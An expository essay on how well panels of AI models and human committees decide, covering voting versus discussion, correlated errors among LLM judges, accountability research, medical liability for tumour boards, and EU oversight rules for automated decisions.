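Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from that of discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets, then either voted at once or discussed their answers first. The researchers tried three discussion formats, and the table shows the one that did best for each model after two rounds.

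| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Immediate vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Discussion beat immediate voting on a few of the test sets but did worse on average, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. With a larger Qwen model, voting and the best discussions did about equally well.

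Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Picture each copy's beliefs as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has heard. Suppose the urn holds $A$ balls, a share $p$ of them in the correct colour, and the copy hears $n$ answers, each with the same chance $p$ of being correct. The expected share of correct balls afterwards is

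$$\frac{pA + pn}{A + n} = p.$$

A single discussion may move the copy towards the right answer or away from it, but on average its belief does not change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The equation describes one member's belief, but the group's vote can still get worse. Suppose that five members are each right 60% of the time. If they err independently, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If discussion always makes them unanimous without making any of them more accurate, the vote is right only 60% of the time, because their errors are no longer independent.

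In this model, the copies respond only to how many of them gave each answer, not to the reasons. On problems like the baguette puzzle, correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, so discussion helps. Choi and colleagues created the same advantage artificially by preventing copies from changing a correct answer. That raised Qwen's average to as much as 83.6%, but the rule requires knowing the answer in advance. A more practical version, in which a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority, raised the average for two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the result of an immediate vote.

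The equation also fails for an individual copy when the others are more or less accurate than it is. A weak model tends to become more accurate when influenced by stronger ones, and a strong model tends to become less accurate when influenced by weaker ones. The equation also doesn't cover panels whose members have different facts, as in HiddenBench, where a message can contain new evidence as well as an opinion.

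The two experiments gave opposite results on arithmetic. For Du and colleagues' ChatGPT copies, voting added two percentage points to accuracy and discussion added nearly 15. For Choi and colleagues' Qwen copies, voting raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0%, while two rounds of discussion lowered it to 76% in one format. The ChatGPT copies may have been making the same mistakes as each other, which a vote can't fix, while the Qwen copies made different ones. The better procedure also depends on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that requiring consensus improved results by 2.8% on questions of knowledge, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning problems. An organisation would have to test both procedures on the kind of case it reviews.

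### Giving up a right answer

Qwen's arithmetic results also show that discussion can greatly reduce accuracy. Before discussion, the copies' majority answer was right 99% of the time. After three rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers, it was right 67% of the time, which is worse than one copy working alone. In another format, where a central copy read the others' answers and wrote the group's reply, accuracy was 43% after two rounds. Many copies must have dropped a correct answer after reading incorrect ones.

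Carro and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment with copies of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. Copies in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one. Choi and colleagues cite other work in which panels converged on the majority's opinion even when it was a common misconception.

Du and colleagues thought their models were "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers. But Ersoz's simulated jurors, some of whom had instructions to be certain, almost never reached a verdict. A useful panel member changes its position when it hears a good argument, but not just because it is outnumbered, and it is hard to produce that behavior with an instruction about how stubborn to be.

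People also give way to majorities. The side that starts with most of the votes on a jury usually wins. Voting before any discussion avoids this problem for both people and models, but it also prevents the members from learning from one another.

### The cost of shared errors

Even members who never communicate may make the same mistakes. Suppose that three reviewers decide whether a study is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

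$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of cases. Now suppose that in half of all cases the three don't really judge separately. They share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong, again with a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority's error rate becomes

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 2.8\% = 6.4\%.$$

| Reviewers | Independent errors | Half of cases shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
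| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding reviewers never brings the last column below 5%, because extra votes can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. The example assumes a simple majority vote among equally accurate reviewers, who choose between two answers, one of them correct. It also assumes that reviewers are no more likely to err on the shared cases than on the others. If the shared cases are the hard ones, as seems likely, the minimum is higher than 5%.

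Some organisations might prefer to approve a study only if every reviewer agrees. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies model panels that use this rule to check database code. If three reviewers' errors were independent, all three would miss a dangerous study 0.1% of the time. If the reviewers were instead right or wrong together in half of cases, and erred independently in the rest, all three would miss it 5.05% of the time, about half as often as a single reviewer. The rule would also block 27% of safe studies if errors were independent, and 19% if they were partly shared, because a single wrongful objection is enough to stop a study.

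### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did this 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

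Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even students who have never met fall for the same trick option. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

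$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. With more than two options, the full measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it also accounts for each model's confidence.

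By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also found that models give higher marks to models that resemble them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A hospital that uses one model to recommend treatment and a similar one to check it should therefore expect the check to be lenient.

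Measurements from 2026 convert these correlations into votes. If the errors of $n$ reviewers have an average correlation $\rho$, the panel contains about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best member and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When they were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

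In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better of two answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, fairly close to the 0.5 in the worked example above, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be right 98% of the time, but the models' vote was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, their vote was right 68% of the time, below the members' average of 71%.

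Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 4% of the "correct" answers are wrong, and that good models otherwise err independently on 4% of questions. The models would all lose marks on the same bad questions, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key would have only a small effect on their estimate. However, they tested this on a panel of weaker models, which made so many errors of their own that a few bad questions would hardly matter.

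### Whether human reviewers are more independent

Members of a human committee have often read the same textbooks, trained in the same hospitals and picked up the same habits, so their errors are correlated too. None of these studies measured the correlation for doctors, but earlier research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The paper itself asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The people were forecasting other events, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Nine forecasters are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, but to only 1.3 at 0.77.

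Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence questions, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen. If most people misread a sentence, their answer was counted as correct, and the models that read it properly were counted as making the same error.

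Barnett and colleagues' study of online teaching cases provides indirect evidence about whether doctors make the same mistakes. Pooling nine solvers' diagnoses raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even in the stricter test, whereas Kohli's panel of nine models was only about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A diagnosis can be wrong in many ways, so doctors who are wrong tend to give different answers, while those who are right agree. Still, pooling could not have helped that much if the solvers had usually made the same mistakes.

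Decisions can also be correlated across institutions that use AI models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unqualified. But if one model underrates a good candidate, the others may too, and the same could happen to an unusual but sound study reviewed by several automated ethics boards.

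### Remedies that researchers have tested

Choosing models from different developers does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's main test, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Among strong models, Hossain and colleagues found no real difference between same-developer and different-developer pairs. Mixing models did help in Carro and colleagues' discussions, where minority members of mixed groups gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

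Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel much more independent, because weak models make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six strong ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak models also make more mistakes, and the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models. On the safety questions, the mixed panel did best of all the panels, with 71.3%.

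Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that their 32 models together were worth about two independent votes. Starting with a panel of the five or seven most accurate models, they replaced one or two that duplicated the others with models ranked 15th or lower for accuracy, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They picked the replacements using the same questions on which they measured the gain, so the benefit on new cases would probably be smaller.

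Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and making the answers more random all left Kohli's nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy also did little. The best reliable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's actual vote and what independent judges would have achieved.

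Repeated answers from one model are even less useful for some tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Even 30 answers from 30 different models would be worth only 1.65 independent ones. Asking again removes random slips, as it did for Qwen's arithmetic, but a model that has learned something false will usually repeat it.

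Separate first judgements are useful because they prevent members from copying each other, but they don't make the members' knowledge more varied. Kohli's models never saw one another's answers and still made the same mistakes. Giving members different information should help more, since one member can then catch an error that another has no way to notice, but panels on HiddenBench often failed to share such information unless the procedure drew it out. None of these experiments gave members different tools, such as the database search that could have exposed the fake device study.

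Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a panel on a small set of cases with trusted answers, to find out how accurate the members are and which mistakes they share. A hospital could do this for scans, because later results often show whether a scan was misread. It would be much harder for treatment recommendations or ethics decisions, which seldom have a certain answer.

A person could also join the panel, though Kohli lists mixed panels of people and models as an open question. If one doctor and three models each had a vote, the models would usually outvote the doctor, even though three strong models may be worth only about 1.4 independent judges. It would make more sense to treat the doctor's disagreement as a reason to reopen the case.

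## Who answers for a committee's decision and for an automated one

If a hospital lets three models recommend a treatment and one doctor approve it, an injured patient can sue only the doctor, the hospital or the company that supplied the software. When a tumour board decides instead, a dozen specialists may have heard the case, and any of them could have objected.

People use "shared accountability" for several things that don't always occur together. Committee members may take more care because they expect to justify themselves, or less because each expects only a small part of the blame. The person affected by the decision may also have someone to question, who can explain it and perhaps change it. A jury offers little of any of these, since it gives no reasons and disbands after the verdict, but jurors often deliberate seriously.

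### When expecting to explain a decision improves it

In a 1983 experiment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to read the evidence in a criminal case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Most gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. People who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict didn't make this mistake, and they remembered more of the evidence. Telling people this only after they had read the evidence didn't help.

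In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research that followed and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose views they don't know. They then look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, because they can't tell what the objections will be. Tetlock told *Government Executive* (2017) that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

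When people know what their audience thinks, it is easiest to agree. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. People who have already committed to a position tend to put their effort into defending it. Hall (2015) also cites studies that link accountability to flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

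What people have to justify also matters. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) reports three experiments in which people answered either for how they reached a judgement or for how it turned out. Those who answered for the process made better judgements on simple tasks, where each clue added a fixed amount to the answer, but no better ones on tasks where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Many tumour board cases are of the second kind. For example, a weak heart matters much more if the treatment is major surgery.

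Committees seldom meet the conditions under which accountability helps. Members of a tumour board usually know what their senior colleagues prefer. An ethics committee writes its reasons to the investigator after it has voted, when members have a decision to defend. This may be why making groups answer to an outside audience didn't improve their discussions in the hidden-profile experiment described by Nicholson and colleagues. A committee could do better by telling members, before they read the file, that an outside reviewer will ask one of them, chosen at random, how the group reached its decision.

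A model has no reputation or licence to lose. Telling it that it must justify its answer may lead to a fuller one, but the threat of a lawsuit can only make its developer more careful. The model can still serve part of the purpose of accountability by answering a patient's questions for hours. But it can't change the treatment plan unless someone has authorized it to, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its recommendation.

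### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the opposite danger in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it may be hard to find anyone responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

Suppose an ethics committee approves a trial that injures someone. The chair relied on the primary reviewer, who relied on a statistician's view that the risk was low. The statistician had assumed a doctor on the committee would check the drug's side effects, and the doctor had assumed the reviewer would. Each made a small, fairly ordinary mistake, and none of them alone would have approved the trial.

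Thompson argued for judging each person by what they contributed, with allowance for ignorance or pressure that they couldn't reasonably have avoided. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that punishes people for things they may not have been able to control. He also rejected blaming the whole group equally, because that treats someone who objected like someone who didn't read the file. His approach requires a record of who did what. Stark found that ethics board minutes present the board as a single actor, which leaves out much of that information.

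### Whether tumour board members are liable

The law in common-law countries such as Britain and Australia is closer to Thompson's approach than many doctors realise. Sappideen writes in *Medical teams and the standard of care in negligence* that a team can't be liable as a collective, and that members aren't normally liable for each other's conduct. A patient has to show that a particular doctor was negligent, or that a hospital is responsible for what its doctors did.

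Karas, Rankin and Stone (2020), in *Medicolegal Considerations in Multidisciplinary Cancer Care*, describe Sidhom and Poulsen's survey of 136 doctors from 18 tumour boards at four Australian hospitals. Only 48% believed they were individually liable for the board's decisions, with 58% believing this on boards where the patient attended and 37% on boards that only discussed the case. Although 85% had at some time disagreed with a decision in an important way, 71% hadn't formally dissented when this happened. Some may have thought the decision was reasonable even though they would have chosen differently, but a doctor who feels little responsibility for a decision also has less reason to dispute it.

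*Medicolegal implications of a multidisciplinary approach to cancer care* (Evans, Zorbas and colleagues, 2008) reports on a 2007 workshop where Australian doctors, lawyers, ethicists and patient representatives tried to settle who is responsible for what when a board recommends treatment. The workshop concluded that anyone who contributes to a recommendation shares responsibility for it, but only within their area of expertise, so a radiologist doesn't answer for the choice of chemotherapy. The doctor treating the patient must make sure the board has accurate information. Boards should record who contributed and who disagreed, and tell the patient about any disagreement.

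Courts have accepted that a doctor can owe a duty of care to a patient they have never met. Gardner and Wang, in *Medicolegal issues associated with multidisciplinary teams*, describe a 1980 case from New South Wales in which an orthopaedic surgeon asked a neurosurgeon for a second opinion. The neurosurgeon decided to see the patient later in her stay, and by then she was permanently paralysed. The court held that he owed her a duty because he knew that her safety partly depended on his advice. A more recent American decision found that a duty exists when a doctor can foresee that someone will rely on the advice.

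A board member who says nothing may not escape either. Gardner and Wang warn that, unless the notes record a dissent or an abstention, a lawyer could argue that everyone present supported the plan. "Disgruntled wallflower is the wrong part to play," writes Studdert (2008), in *Can liability rules keep pace with best practice?*

Much of this remains untested in court. In 2008 Studdert thought a negligence claim over a board's decision was only a matter of time, but in 2020 Karas and colleagues still knew of no widely reported case against a team itself in any common-law country. *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer* reports that lawyers have alleged that boards breached their duty of care, but these allegations don't establish how a court would rule.

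A recent English case involved a team, but the question of who answers for a group's recommendation didn't come up. In the High Court's *Alison Marie Tarrant v Simon Monkhouse* (2025), a woman sued her surgeon over serious complications after weight-loss surgery. The surgeon worked with a multidisciplinary team, but he was the only defendant. The judge dismissed the claim, according to *Determining Reliability in Clinical Negligence Litigation* (2025) by Clyde & Co, whose lawyers defended the surgeon. The judge thought it improbable that the surgeon or his team would have failed to record important symptoms if the patient had reported them, so the team's habit of keeping records helped the surgeon.

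When a National Health Service doctor is negligent, the patient normally sues the hospital, which pays any damages. British doctors still face professional discipline as individuals. The General Medical Council, which licenses them, says in its guidance *Leadership and management* that they answer for any medical advice they give, including as members of a decision-making body. The Vascular Society's *MDT decision-making* points out that a doctor can therefore lose their registration over a team's decision.

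### Approval as protection

Some British clinicians worry that colleagues now fear making decisions without a board's approval. In the Royal College of Radiologists' survey, defensive medicine was one reason boards still discuss patients who don't need to be discussed.

A board can offer doctors legal protection. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, and a patient will find it harder to argue that ten specialists were unreasonable than that one was. However, *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer* notes that a missing core member undermines "the collective protection of a group decision", because the board then lacks the relevant expertise.

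Protection encourages doctors to refer patients, but it can also discourage them from departing from the board's advice. In France, a doctor who deviates from a board's plan must record the reason in the patient's file, according to Karas and colleagues. A doctor who follows the plan doesn't have to. The rule is sensible when the board knows more than the doctor, but when only the doctor has met the patient, it gives the extra paperwork to the better-informed person.

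A hospital could create the same imbalance by requiring doctors to explain why they rejected a model's advice but not why they accepted it. It could instead ask for a sentence of explanation either way, at least in a random sample of cases.

A model's agreement doesn't offer the same legal protection as a board's, because a model isn't a body of doctors. That could change if doctors come to rely on such systems. Studdert notes that a new approach to treatment carries more legal risk while it is unusual, but once it becomes standard, not using it is riskier. In a few years, doctors might consult a model mainly to protect themselves in a lawsuit.

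### The people left when a model replaces the group

The company that develops a model controls its training, but it doesn't see the patient and may never have intended the model for cancer treatment. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the system's complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The rules cover products that go on sale after that date.

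The hospital chooses the system, decides which patients it will assess, and sets how long doctors have to check its advice. The Society of British Neurological Surgeons (SBNS) already expects organisations to answer for what their teams do and to show that those teams are competent and well supported. There is no obvious reason to expect less when software does the team's work. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed about fares by the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

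The doctor who signs off on a model's treatment plan may have less control over it than the other parties involved. On a tumour board, each member is responsible for their own area of expertise. A surgeon who approves a model's plan also approves its reading of the pathology and its choice of chemotherapy, which the surgeon may not be qualified to check. Automation can therefore solve the problem of many hands by making one person answer for everything, whether or not that is fair.

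The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. Much of the public discussion was about their errors.

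In a later case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but hadn't predicted her path correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She failed at her job, but people do this job badly because it consists of watching a machine that nearly always works.

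Medicine had this problem before AI. Medical Brief describes a report in which the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors in legal trouble, complains that expert witnesses focus on the individual doctor even when the workplace contributed to the failure. The society has an interest in saying so, but it cites the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a British doctor convicted of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015 after a six-year-old died of sepsis. The hospital's computer system had failed that day, which delayed test results. She lost her licence to practise and got it back only on appeal.

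### Whether one signatory catches the model's mistakes

Holding the signing doctor responsible would be fairer if one careful person could reliably catch a model's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of its suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

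| | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. Its suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust it. A good system in a hospital would make many more than ten correct suggestions between mistakes.

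Doctors don't always defer to machines. In another 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight on average and were no more accurate overall with its help. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. The two experiments are compatible, because a doctor can ignore good advice on one patient and accept bad advice on the next. The doctor's signature on a form doesn't show whether either mistake occurred.

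Accountability can reduce over-reliance on automation, depending on what people are accountable for. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students use a flight simulator with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer mistakes from over-relying on the aid, but those accountable for other aspects of the task did not get the same benefit. A hospital that judges doctors by how quickly they clear a list of recommendations therefore should not expect that accountability to reduce over-reliance.

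A signature also means little if the person signing has no time to review the case. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the system, but if the figure is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files.

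A hospital can measure how well its doctors check the recommendations they sign. It could occasionally insert a recommendation with a known serious error and see whether the doctor stops it, with a second person ready to cancel the order if the doctor doesn't. It could also have the doctor write down a plan before seeing the model's, as the board in Mainz did. This takes longer, but it makes disagreements visible and gives the doctor practice at deciding alone.

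### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules address several of the ways a signatory can end up blamed for errors they had little power to prevent, but they don't specify how long a doctor should have for each review or how many errors the doctor should catch.

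The high-risk category includes medical AI that needs an outside safety assessment and systems that help judges apply the law to a case. Tools for ethics committees and for a company's own product reviews aren't on the Act's list, so Meta could probably automate most of its reviews without triggering Article 14. Meta's settlement with American regulators doesn't require human reviewers either.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Article 14 therefore may not yet apply to a treatment recommender that a hospital buys in December 2026.

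When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, the Act bars the organisation from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The two people don't have to discuss the match. The Act's introductory text suggests it could be enough for the system's log to record their separate checks.

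Requiring both checkers to agree is a form of aggregation. But they see the same pair of images and know what the system concluded, so they are likely to miss many of the same false matches. In another of Skitka and Mosier's flight experiments, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to follow the automated aid when it was wrong. The participants were students, and trained checkers who can't see each other's answers might do better.

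Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, with tighter limits where the decision uses health data. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

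Article 22 can still apply when a person signs the decision but merely passes on the machine's answer. European regulators expect the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a December 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. By the same reasoning, a treatment recommendation that doctors almost always follow might count as the decision. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept stricter limits for health data.

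These rights give people someone to question, which tumour boards don't always do. Karas and colleagues cite an audit of 51 Australian boards in which a third of patients didn't know that a board would discuss their case, and so couldn't ask about the meeting.

### Rules that require a meeting

Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 requires anyone to deliberate, so one competent person with real authority can satisfy both. English cancer care has also moved away from compulsory discussion, with the 2020 guidance on streamlining.

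Some older rules require a meeting. Jurors must deliberate before they return a verdict. Under the American Common Rule, an ethics committee must meet to review any study that isn't exempt or eligible for quicker review. A majority of its members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. A model could prepare every paper for that meeting, but an institution couldn't lawfully cancel the meeting and have the chair sign the model's report.

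The Common Rule also requires the minutes to summarise the discussion of controverted issues and how the committee resolved them, which gives an auditor something to check. But if nobody at the meeting raised an issue, as often happened with risk and benefit in the meetings that Lidz and colleagues recorded, the minutes can be complete without mentioning it.
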